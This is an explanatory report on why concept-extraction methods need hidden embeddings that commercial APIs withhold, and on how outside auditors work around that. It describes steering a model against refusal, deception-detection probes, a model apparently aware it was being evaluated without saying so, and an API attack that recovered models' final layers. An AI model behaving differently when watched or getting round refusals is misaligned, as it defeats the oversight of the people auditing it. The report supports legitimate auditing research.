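# Concept extraction and API-only language models: why methods that need hidden embeddings cannot be run on them, and what auditors do instead

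## Hidden embeddings and what an API returns

Concept extraction is a group of methods for finding human-readable ideas, such as refusal or dishonesty, in the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and large ones run chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The methods belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how these networks produce their outputs. Asking the model for an explanation is no substitute for these methods. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to match what the model computed.

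To extract concepts from a model, a researcher needs the vectors inside it. Most people who use the strongest models have no access to those vectors. They send requests over the internet to an API (application programming interface), which returns text and at most a few probabilities. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes how this has split the research. The leading companies study their own models privately, while academic groups study small open models and hope that the findings carry over.

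### From a prompt to a completion

Suppose a customer sends the prompt "Is Paris in France? Answer yes or no." The provider's software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table it learned in training.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind modern language models, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector further. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives. After ten layers, a token's vector is the sum of its starting vector and everything those layers have added. This running sum is the token's hidden embedding at that layer, also called a hidden state or an activation.

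Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. For each token, each layer produces a hidden embedding of 4,096 numbers. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 hidden embeddings, or about 13 million numbers, before the model generates its first word.

To choose the next token, the model needs only the last-layer vector at the final position. Call that vector z, after a normalising step that rescales it. The model also holds one vector u(t) for every token t in the vocabulary. Multiplying z and u(t) entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's logit, its raw score:

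logit(t) = z · u(t)

A function called softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the scores become probabilities that sum to one. In logarithms this is a subtraction:

log P(t) = z · u(t) − C

where C is the logarithm of that total and is the same for every token. The software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one, until the model produces a marker that ends the response. The text that comes out is the completion.

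Because of the constant C, an outsider can work out the differences between logits from probabilities alone, but not the logits themselves. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%, and their logarithms are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. Logits of 8, 6 and 5 would give exactly the same probabilities, so nobody can tell which set produced them. But the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by 2, as do their logits, because C cancels. Chlenski and colleagues build their method on this difference, the log-odds, which is an exactly linear function of z and can be computed from two log-probabilities. It is a single number, whereas z in Llama 3.1-8B has 4,096.

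Very little of this reaches the customer. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, shows a sample response for GPT-6.2 Astra that contains an identifier, the model's name, the text of the reply, the reason the model stopped, token counts and an empty field for log-probabilities. The field is also empty when a customer doesn't request log-probabilities, so the sample doesn't show whether the model can return them. The weights, the hidden embeddings and the full set of logits stay on the provider's machines. Some of the text may stay there too. Many current models generate reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, offers customers a summary of it.

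### Three things called "embedding"

The word "embedding" has three meanings in this field, and confusing them leads people to think an API already offers what concept extraction needs.

One meaning of "embedding" is a token's input vector, which the model looks up before the first layer. The vector is the same wherever the token occurs. For example, "bank" has the same input vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

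A hidden embedding at a middle layer is different in each of those sentences because attention has already mixed in the surrounding words. Concept extraction works on these vectors, which can also reflect properties of the whole passage that no single word carries, such as whether the model will refuse the request.

The third meaning of "embedding" is the single vector that a commercial service, called an embedding endpoint, produces from a whole text. Several providers run such endpoints, and OpenAI recommends its own for uses such as search and clustering. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a program can find related documents by comparing their vectors.

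An embedding endpoint does not return a chat model's hidden embeddings, because it runs a separate model built for comparing texts. Its vectors have no fixed relation to those hidden embeddings. Even if the provider had built the embedding model from a chat model, further training would have changed the weights, and the customer would still get one vector per text instead of one for each token at each layer.

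A more basic difficulty is that the embeddings endpoint's output depends only on the words it receives. Suppose a chat model writes "I do not know the password", and an auditor wants to find out whether the model was computing something that contradicts the sentence. The endpoint returns the same vector whether a truthful model, a deceptive model or a person wrote it. The auditor can use the vector to learn what the text is about, which is sometimes useful, but not to detect a difference between the text and the state that produced it.

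### Supervised and unsupervised concept extraction

Feldhus and Kopf use "concept" to mean a human-understandable description of some regularity that a model has learned in training. Examples include words that start with "anti-", direct objects, names of capital cities, and legal terminology. A concept rarely corresponds to a single neuron. Models store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Most methods therefore look for directions in the whole space of hidden embeddings.

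Supervised methods start from labelled examples. A researcher studying dishonesty, for example, collects true and false statements, runs them through the model and records the hidden embeddings at some layer. The researcher then uses the embeddings to train a probe, a small classifier that tells the two groups apart, or to compute a concept vector, the direction from one group to the other. These methods take little compute and their results are easy to check against the labels, but they can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for.

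Unsupervised methods find candidate concepts from the structure of the hidden embeddings of unlabelled text. Clustering groups embeddings that lie close together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents each embedding as a handful of active features out of many thousands, where each feature ideally corresponds to one concept. A person or another language model must then read the texts that belong to a cluster or activate a feature and give it a name.

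The naming is a weak point. In an early test that Feldhus and Kopf report, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe every neuron of GPT-2 XL, an older open model. They then checked how well a model could predict each neuron's activity from its description. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached a score of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. SAE features should be easier to describe than neurons, though the survey also cites results in which SAEs did worse than simple linear probes.

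Both families need a large collection of hidden embeddings from the model under study. The survey's overview of the literature shows the effect of this requirement: the language models analyzed are GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini appear only as tools that write the descriptions.

### A ladder of access

The table lists the levels of access to a model from least to most. Each level includes what the levels above it offer.

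| Access | What the outsider gets | Concept extraction it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | The text of each reply | Neither family. Auditors can test behaviour, question the model, or study its text with another model |
| Top-K log-probabilities | Log-probabilities of the K likeliest tokens at each position of the reply | Neither family. Auditors can compute log-odds between listed tokens and watch them shift as the prompt changes |
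| All logits | A raw score for every token in the vocabulary | Both families, but at the last layer only |
| Hidden embeddings, read only | The vector of every token at every layer | Both families at any layer |
| Hidden embeddings, read and write | The same vectors, and the ability to change them while the model runs | Both families, plus steering |
| Weights | The complete model | All of the above, plus retraining and tracing a computation through individual components |

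Auditors call access black-box when they can only send inputs and see outputs (completions, log-probabilities or logits). They call it white-box when they can read or change the hidden embeddings or the weights.

Llama 3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its full set of logits consists of that many different weighted sums of the same 4,096 numbers. That is far more than it takes to preserve everything in z, and a researcher could train a probe on the logits much as on z itself. Twenty log-probabilities contain only a small part of that information, and they may leave out tokens an auditor needs. For example, an auditor can compute the log-odds of "yes" against "no" only if both words are on the list. Chlenski and colleagues kept to classification tasks partly because the most likely tokens there form a small, predictable set. They expect many more missing values in open-ended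 text.

Write access matters because a probe establishes only a correlation. If a classifier can detect from a hidden embedding that a statement is false, the information is present, but the model may not use it. In steering, a researcher adds the concept vector to the hidden embeddings during a run and observes whether the output changes. If it does, the vector affects the model's behaviour.

Chlenski and colleagues propose a principle of least privilege, under which a measurement should require no more access to the target model than is needed to support the claim. Log-probabilities are enough to support a claim about which sentence in a prompt changed an answer from "no" to "yes", because an auditor can delete each sentence in turn and record how much the log-odds change. The auditor needs hidden embeddings to support a claim that the model represented the answer as false while giving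 it.

### What the providers return in late 2026

No major commercial API gives customers the hidden embeddings of a chat model. Access to log-probabilities varies, and APIs for the strongest models increasingly withhold them.

OpenAI's API has a setting for the number of likely alternatives to return with each token, up to 20. Whether it works depends on the model and on a second setting, reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, customers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that these three return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, although the guide does not guarantee it. The 3 September entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*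 (2026) lists log-probabilities among the features that GPT-6 Astra does not support. The 17 November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not make clear whether that model supports them.

GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default. If an auditor turns reasoning off to get numbers, the results may not hold when the model reasons.

The link between reasoning and missing log-probabilities predates GPT-6. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces it to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In June 2026, Chlenski and colleagues left the GPT-5 and Claude families out of their experiments on the ground that neither exposes any log-probabilities to end users, which is too broad a claim for GPT-5. Users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. In their tests, GPT-5.1 returned up to five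 alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and 5.4 at first produced a server error for any request above one. One user later got 20 from GPT-5.4, but not from GPT-5.4 mini. Such partial access would be a poor basis for an audit of eleven models.

Methods that need hidden embeddings still cannot be run on Claude through its API. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's API run on all Claude models. The layer ignores both log-probability settings and always leaves the corresponding response field empty. It also ignores logit bias, a setting that lets customers of some other APIs raise or lower the score of a chosen token.

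A customer can still estimate how likely an answer is by asking the same question many times and counting. This is slow because the compatibility layer returns only one reply per request, and estimating a 10% probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 requests. Because Claude 5 models reason by default, the count also measures how often the model reaches an answer after varying trains of reasoning, not the probability of a token at one fixed point in a text. Very rare tokens may never appear, because recent Claude models sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability, and customers cannot change that figure.

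Google has moved from offering log-probabilities to withdrawing them. In July 2025 it introduced them for Gemini on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, giving scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives. The setting accepts a number from 1 to 20, according to the documentation of LangChain, a software library that connects programs to language models. In the company's announcement, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) wrote that the model's reasoning "is no longer a black box". It was still a black box in the auditors' sense, because log-probabilities are outputs.

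Gemini's support for log-probabilities has not been stable. In October 2025, users reported in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that requests to Gemini 2.5 models had suddenly begun to fail, with no announcement that they could find. Another user reported the same problem with previews of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that models in the 3.X series intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. By then, Gemini 2.5 Flash was returning them again. A forum reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation, and this one does not cover Gemini 4, but it is consistent with the error messages that users quote.

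An audit method that relies on log-probabilities can therefore stop working suddenly, and the auditor may be unable to repeat last month's measurement on this month's model.

These limits don't apply to open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and record or change every hidden embedding. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so researchers can apply the full range of methods to a system close to the frontier, though not to the one that most customers use. However, Chlenski and colleagues lacked the computing power to run the 70-billion-parameter Llama models themselves, so they used hosted versions and had to work from log-probabilities for those models too.

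## Concept vectors from open models: a method that could not be tried on Claude

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervised method that finds concept vectors at every layer of a language model and uses them to detect a concept or steer the model towards it. In February 2026, *Science* published a later version, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin. The researchers worked with open models such as Llama and DeepSeek, and could not test the method on closed commercial models such as Claude, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026).

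The *Science* study covers 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists the classes with examples: fears (of marriage, of buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful), favourite places (Boston) and personas (Ada Lovelace). Finding a concept and steering a model towards it took under a minute on a single A100 graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training samples.

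The method could not be tried on Claude because outsiders lack access to its hidden embeddings, not because of the model's design. Anthropic's researchers have steered a Claude model by changing the activations linked to the Golden Gate Bridge, after which its answers kept returning to the bridge. An outsider who tries the same thing through an API can do only some of the steps.

### Difference of means by hand

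The simplest way to get a concept vector is to subtract one average embedding from another. For example, to get a vector for "fear of marriage", a researcher could run four prompts through a model and record the hidden embedding of the last token at one layer. For simplicity, the embeddings in this example have three numbers instead of 4,096.

| Prompt | Concept present? | Hidden embedding |
|---|---|---|
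| Speak as someone afraid of marriage. Is truth objective? | Yes | (3, 1, 2) |
| Speak as someone afraid of marriage. Can money buy happiness? | Yes | (5, 1, 0) |
| Is truth objective? | No | (1, 1, 2) |
| Can money buy happiness? | No | (1, 3, 0) |

The two embeddings with the concept average (4, 1, 1), and the two without it average (1, 2, 1). The concept vector is the difference:

v = (4, 1, 1) − (1, 2, 1) = (3, −1, 0)

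To score a prompt, the researcher multiplies each entry of its embedding by the matching entry of v and adds up the products. The four training prompts score 8, 14, 2 and 0. The two groups average 11 and 1, so a reasonable cut-off is the midpoint, 6. A new prompt with the embedding (4, 2, 5) scores 3×4 − 1×2 + 0×5 = 10, which is above 6, so the researcher classifies it as containing the concept. The 5 in third place has no effect because both groups have the same average there.

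*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the same formula for real models, then rescales v to length one. In this example, v becomes about (0.95, −0.32, 0). Rescaling shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

An API customer can send all four prompts to Claude but gets back only the four replies, without the embeddings that the method needs to average.

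Difference of means can also miss a concept that is present in the embeddings. Suppose two prompts with the concept have the embeddings (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and two without it have (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference is zero, even though the first number is nonzero only for the prompts with the concept. Beaglehole and his co-authors use a method that can find such a pattern.

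### The algorithm and the access each step needs

The first step, which requires no access to the model, is to collect prompts and label each one 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. For the 512 concepts, the prompts were general statements such as "Life is what you make of it", half of them with a prefix that activates the concept. The examples don't have to come in matched pairs. To separate Isaac Newton from the American footballer Cam Newton, Beaglehole and colleagues used sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles.

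Next, the researcher runs each prompt through the model and saves the last token's hidden embedding at every layer. With 400 prompts and the 32 layers of Llama 3.1-8B, that makes 12,800 vectors, or about 52 million numbers. The paper's pseudo-code does this with a function called GetActivations, which takes the model, the text and a layer number. This step requires read access to hidden embeddings, so the researcher cannot carry it out on Claude.

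The researcher then trains a small predictor for each layer, using a technique called kernel ridge regression. The predictor scores a new embedding z by comparing it with every training embedding x₁ to xₙ:

f(z) = α₁K(z, x₁) + … + αₙK(z, xₙ)

K measures how similar two embeddings are. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The weights α are chosen so that f is near 1 on the prompts with the concept and near 0 on the others. A "ridge" term keeps the weights small so that the predictor doesn't fit chance patterns in the training data.

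A trained predictor can classify embeddings, but it is not yet a vector. To get one, the researcher computes the gradient of f at each training embedding. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding, which give how much f would change if that number rose slightly. Multiplying the gradient by itself as an outer product produces a square table, 4,096 by 4,096 for Llama 3.1-8B, and averaging the tables over all training prompts gives the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

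M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction in which a small step changes f the most on average, regardless of sign. If a concept needs more than one vector, further eigenvectors of M provide the others.

The two-number example shows why the outer products matter. The function f = (first number)²/4 gives the right labels on all four prompts. Its gradients are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0), which average to zero. The minus sign disappears in the outer products, so M has 0.5 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its top eigenvector is (1, 0), the direction that difference of means missed.

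The algorithm then uses M to change its measure of similarity so that distances along the important directions count for more, and trains the predictor again. The method repeats this loop, called a recursive feature machine (RFM), eight times per layer. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out that the RFM was not originally designed to extract concept vectors. An eigenvector can point either way, so Beaglehole and colleagues choose the sign that makes higher scores go with the label 1.

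None of this requires running the language model again. The researcher computes the gradient of the small predictor with respect to the embedding, which takes neither the language model's weights nor its gradients. If a provider handed over a file of labelled embeddings, an auditor could find the concept vectors on a separate computer.

To combine the layers, the researcher scores each embedding against its layer's concept vectors and puts the scores in one list. Two vectors at each of 32 layers give 64 scores, and a second predictor, trained on further labelled examples, uses them to classify the text. Monitoring would require running the model and reading its embeddings for every new text, so a single file from the provider would not be enough.

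Some concepts may be detectable before a model's last layer. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues at the University of Toronto trained linear probes to detect ambition in short texts (*What are They Thinking?*, 2026). On Llama-3-8B the probes were 91% accurate at layer 15 and 92% at the last layer.

Steering is the final step. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the concept vector c to the hidden embedding h of every token, at each layer being steered:

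new h = h + εc

In the three-number example, adding half of v to (1, 1, 2) gives (2.5, 0.5, 2) and raises the score from 2 to 7, past the cut-off. The next layer takes the altered embedding as its input. The strength ε has to be found by trial. For translating program code, the researchers tried values from 0.4 to 0.8 on Llama 3.1-8B and from 4 to 9 on Gemma-2-9B.

This step requires changing the model's internal activations while it runs. An API request contains text and a few settings, and none of the settings lets the customer add a vector between two layers. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) only gives the model more tokens to process. Logit bias, where a provider offers it, changes the scores of individual tokens after the last layer.

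### Reading and writing are separate problems

An API that only returned embeddings would allow detection but not steering. One that only added a customer's vector to the embeddings would be useful only to a customer who already had a concept vector for that model. A vector from Llama would not work, because the numbers in two models' embeddings don't correspond to each other and the embeddings may differ in length.

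Even with both kinds of access, a vector that detects a concept may not steer the model towards it. Beaglehole and colleagues call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question. Their example is English and Chinese, which are trivial to tell apart because they use different characters. Yet a vector learned from a classification task can make the model answer in the other language.

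Glover, in *Caught and Corrected*, describes a difference-of-means vector that detects when a model has chosen to deceive. Its AUROC was 0.84 on the smallest of four open models and between 0.92 and 0.97 on the others. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Adding the vector back also pushed the models towards honesty, even when they were instructed to keep lying. But Glover notes that other researchers have found directions that detect deception and have no such effect when added.

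Steering is also sensitive to small choices in how the vector is extracted. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, repeated the 512-concept test on Llama 3.1-8B and varied which token's embedding they read. Every prompt ended with the same four template tokens, which introduce the assistant's reply. They could steer 74.5% of the fears using the opening marker of this introduction, but only 10.3% using the closing marker. For moods, the closing marker worked better, at 99.0% compared with 72.5% for the opening marker.

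The original study used the closing marker throughout and averaged 49.3% across the five classes. Davarmanesh and colleagues raised this to 78.2% by choosing, at each layer, the token with the most attention to the concept prefix. They passed 90% by also replacing the labels 1 and 0 with the amount of attention. The full procedure reached about 95%, and it requires the model's attention weights as well as its embeddings. If a provider gave auditors only the embedding of one fixed token per prompt, about half of these concepts could wrongly seem impossible to steer.

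For many of the 512 concepts, steering may offer little that a prompt doesn't. The researchers activated each concept with a written prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", which anyone can send to Claude. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can also activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". The best evidence for this is that the researchers, by steering a model against refusal, got it to give instructions for robbing a bank, which it would normally decline to do.

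A vector can also override a clear question. When Llama 3.1-8B was steered with the Isaac Newton vectors and asked about Cam Newton's accomplishments, it described him as an English mathematician who wrote the *Principia*. The quality of the vector affected the result. Steered the other way with vectors from linear regression, the model credited Newton with inventing the first baseball.

### Probes against prompted judges

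The February 2025 version of the paper compares its detectors with language models that were asked for a verdict. The table gives results for the best detector built on Llama 3.1-8B, the same Llama model when prompted, and OpenAI's GPT-4o when prompted. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that were correct. F1, which suits data where one label is rare, combines the share of flagged items that were true cases with the share of true cases that were flagged, and its maximum is 1.

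| Benchmark and task | Measure | Best probe on Llama | Llama, prompted | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: invented answers to questions | Accuracy | 93.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% |
| FAVA: any invented claim in a text | Accuracy | 68.4% | 54.3% | 66.9% |
| HaluEval-Wild: six types of query that invite invention | Accuracy | 70.2% | 39.9% | 46.2% |
| AgentHarm: harmful requests | F1 | 0.815 | 0.575 | 0.127 |
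| ToxicChat: toxic content | F1 | 0.729 | 0.426 | 0.544 |
| TruthGen: untruthful statements | F1 | 0.890 | 0.845 | 0.899 |

For HaluEval, the researchers trained the probes on 3,997 labelled examples. They randomly split another 3,997 in half, using one half for fitting and tuning and the other for testing, and averaged the results of five such splits. The 93.8% is stable, with a reported spread of 0.2 points.

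Other rows are weaker evidence. Each FAVA test used 100 texts, and the gap of 1.5 points is smaller than the spread of either score. GPT-4o was slightly ahead on FAVA by F1. The HaluEval-Wild tests had only 50 queries each. On AgentHarm, GPT-4o did far worse than the much smaller Llama, which suggests that the prompt, or a different definition of harmful, lowered its score more than any lack of ability did. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the table can't show how a current model would do as a judge.

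A seventh test used HaluEval's general category instead of question answering, but kept the concept vectors learned from question answering. The best probe accuracy was 84.6%. Prompted Llama, the probes' base model, got 76.8%, so the probes' lead over it shrank from about 34 points to 8. The paper reports the same GPT-4o scores here as on the first test, down to the margins of error, which looks like a copying mistake.

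In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) give a reason to expect such variation. They tracked hidden embeddings across the layers of several open models and found that the embeddings of true and invented answers separate more clearly for short factual questions than for summaries or common misconceptions, where they often overlap.

In these tests, Llama read texts supplied by the benchmark, and the probes classified those texts from Llama's embeddings. The tests did not show whether the probes could detect Llama making something up in its own writing. A probe of this kind can be used on anyone's writing, including Claude's, if an auditor feeds the text to an open model.

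### Labels or internal access?

On HaluEval, the probes beat GPT-4o by 28.6 points. The probes used hidden embeddings and were trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same task, whereas GPT-4o was only given a prompt. An auditor of a closed model needs to know which of these two advantages produced the gap, because the auditor can buy labelled examples but cannot access hidden embeddings.

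The choice of algorithm made almost no difference on HaluEval. Ordinary logistic regression, applied to each layer and then to the combined scores, reached 93.5%, 0.3 points below the recursive feature machines.

The strongest argument for internal access is that the same Llama model scored 60.0% when asked and 93.8% when probed. Beaglehole and colleagues take results like this as evidence that models "know more than they tell". The embeddings contained information that the model's answers did not convey. However, the probe may also have learned from its labels what the benchmark counts as an invented answer, which a bare prompt does not specify.

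LLM-Check, a method for detecting invented content from statistics of the model's internal state, without labels, scored 51.6% on the same test. A coin toss would score about the same if half the answers were invented. LLM-Check is only one method of this kind, and on FAVA it scored 65.0%, close to the best probe's score.

The paper includes one labeling method that needs no access to a model's internals, and it outperformed the probes. This text classifier, which its developers had trained for the ToxicChat benchmark, reached an F1 of 0.772 on it. The best probe, on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, reached 0.754. The classifier needs only the text, so it would work just as well on a closed model's output.

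Abdelwahab and colleagues found something similar when they trained a probe on the average of the tokens' input vectors, which reflects little more than which words occurred. This probe detected ambition with 87% accuracy, only a few points below the probes on deeper layers. The advantage of the deeper layers was clearer in 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed the concept. Averaging the layer-13 embeddings over all the words so far lost the signal, but the embedding of the latest word at that layer still tracked the concept.

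Training a text classifier on the same 3,997 HaluEval examples would settle the question. If the classifier scored above 90%, access to Llama's embeddings would account for very little of the lead over GPT-4o. The paper doesn't include this comparison, but its evidence suggests that labels account for much of the lead, at least where the concept is visible in the text, as it was in all of these benchmarks.

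### What an outside auditor loses

If a concept is visible in the text, an auditor can often replace a probe with a trained text classifier or a second language model, but the replacement usually takes more compute. A probe with one concept vector per layer and a linear classifier on top needs about 131,000 multiplications to score a token on Llama 3.1-8B, whereas the model itself performs roughly 8 billion to process that token. The probe reuses embeddings the model has already computed, so *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, puts its extra compute near zero. Monitoring with an equally capable language model can double the compute for each query. The difference grows with the number of concepts, since each new probe adds a few more vectors, while a prompted monitor may need another run.

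The auditor also cannot test what a concept does inside the model. Suppose Claude refuses a harmless question about chemistry. It may have represented the request as malicious or reacted to a particular word. An auditor who could edit Claude's hidden embeddings could subtract the vector for malicious intent, keep the prompt the same, and see whether Claude still refuses. Through the API, the auditor can only reword the question, which changes both the prompt and the model's internal state.

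Even with write access to a model's embeddings, tests that add a concept vector need care. *Manifold Steering*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows that a model's representations of the seven days of the week lie in a circle. Adding a vector to one of these points generally moves it off the circle, to a place the model may never use. If the output then changes, the cause could be the unusual embedding rather than the concept.

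The most serious loss is access to concepts that a model represents but doesn't express. Abdelwahab and colleagues point out that a second model reading the output can only infer what the first was computing from the language it used. That inference fails when the first model is trying to mislead. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, an audit used a tool that translates hidden embeddings into sentences. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the tool revealed signs that the model thought it was being evaluated, though it had not said so. An outside auditor with only the replies would have had no direct way to see this, and might have taken good behaviour in a test as evidence of how the model behaves in use.

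## Recovering the last layer from output probabilities

A language model's output probabilities contain far more information about its hidden embeddings than its text does. The model computes every logit from the same last-layer vector z, as logit(t) = z · u(t), where u(t) is the output vector for token t. Given enough logits, an outsider can work backwards to z, up to an unknown change of coordinates. In 2024, researchers used this relationship to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models through the company's API.

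An outsider could in principle use the same relationship to detect any concept that a linear probe can find in z, but providers return too few probabilities for this. The method also doesn't recover activations from the middle layers, where researchers look for many concepts.

### Four tokens and two dimensions

Take a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and hidden embeddings of two numbers, z = (a, b). Each token t has its own vector u(t), which determines its logit for a given z.

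| Token | u(t) | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | a |
| no | (0, 1) | b |
| maybe | (1, 1) | a + b |
| never | (1, −1) | a − b |

Three prompts then give these results:

| Prompt | z | yes | no | maybe | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| C | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose an outsider sees only the logits. The logits for prompt C are twice those for A minus those for B. The logits for any further prompt will also be a combination of those for A and B, because two numbers determine all four logits. Each logit vector has four entries, but the vectors span only two dimensions, so the set has a rank of two.

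The vectors u(t) form the rows of a table W, called the projection matrix, and the logits are the product Wz. In Llama 3.1-8B, W has about 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns. If an outsider collects logit vectors from 4,096 sufficiently different prompts, every other logit vector the model can produce is a linear combination of them.

An outsider can measure the rank without knowing W or any z. They collect logit vectors from more prompts than the model could have hidden dimensions, then apply singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a table of numbers and gives each one a size, called its singular value. The singular values drop sharply after the last real direction, though not exactly to zero, because computers round numbers.

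If an API returns log-probabilities, an outsider can recover only the differences between logits. In the toy model, the log-probability of "no" minus that of "yes" is b − a, and the log-probability of "maybe" minus that of "yes" is b. This gives the pair y = (b − a, b), which is (−1, 1) for prompt A, (2, 3) for B and (−4, −1) for C. These pairs contain the same information as z in different coordinates.

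### Ada and Babbage

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this argument to five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They first tested it on open models, whose hidden sizes are known. It gave the correct size of 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, but 757 instead of 768 for GPT-2 Small. They then inspected GPT-2 Small and found that its final embeddings span only 757 dimensions at normal numerical precision. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model uses, which can be fewer than its designers gave it.

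The table gives the results for four of the OpenAI models.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all the sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. The researchers didn't recover W for these models. For Ada and Babbage, the typical error in an entry of the recovered W was less than 0.001. By comparison, a randomly initialised matrix was off by about 0.02 in the researchers' tests on open models.

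Even for Ada and Babbage, the researchers recovered W only up to an unknown change of coordinates. To see why, suppose a second model stores (b − a, b) wherever the toy model stores (a, b), and has different token vectors to match: (−1, 1) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no", (−1, 2) for "maybe" and (−1, 0) for "never". Both models produce the same logits for every prompt, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by querying them. Carlini and colleagues proved that complete transformers have the same problem, because one can rewrite every layer to use the new coordinates.

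The normalising step before the last layer narrows the possibilities for W by giving every embedding the same length, which places them all on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid, as *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains. The ellipsoid's shape shows how W stretches the sphere, leaving only a rotation unknown. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, recovered the matrix of a 64-dimensional toy model in this way. Carlini and colleagues showed that this is possible for real models too, but had no efficient algorithm.

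At the time, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens. The researchers used these together with logit bias to obtain the rest. They warned the affected providers in December 2023. Google then changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, according to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Both companies limited the use of log-probabilities and logit bias together. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the method didn't work on Claude.

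OpenAI's customers noticed the change. One wrote in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that logit bias still influenced which tokens the model chose but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities. Another reported the same thing in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* and found that the API now returned the top 20 tokens instead of the top five.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, made the same discovery at about the same time and published an estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's embedding size. They collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. But they guessed that the size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only add dimensions.

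They also proposed that auditors use the space spanned by a model's outputs as its signature. If the probabilities change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model.

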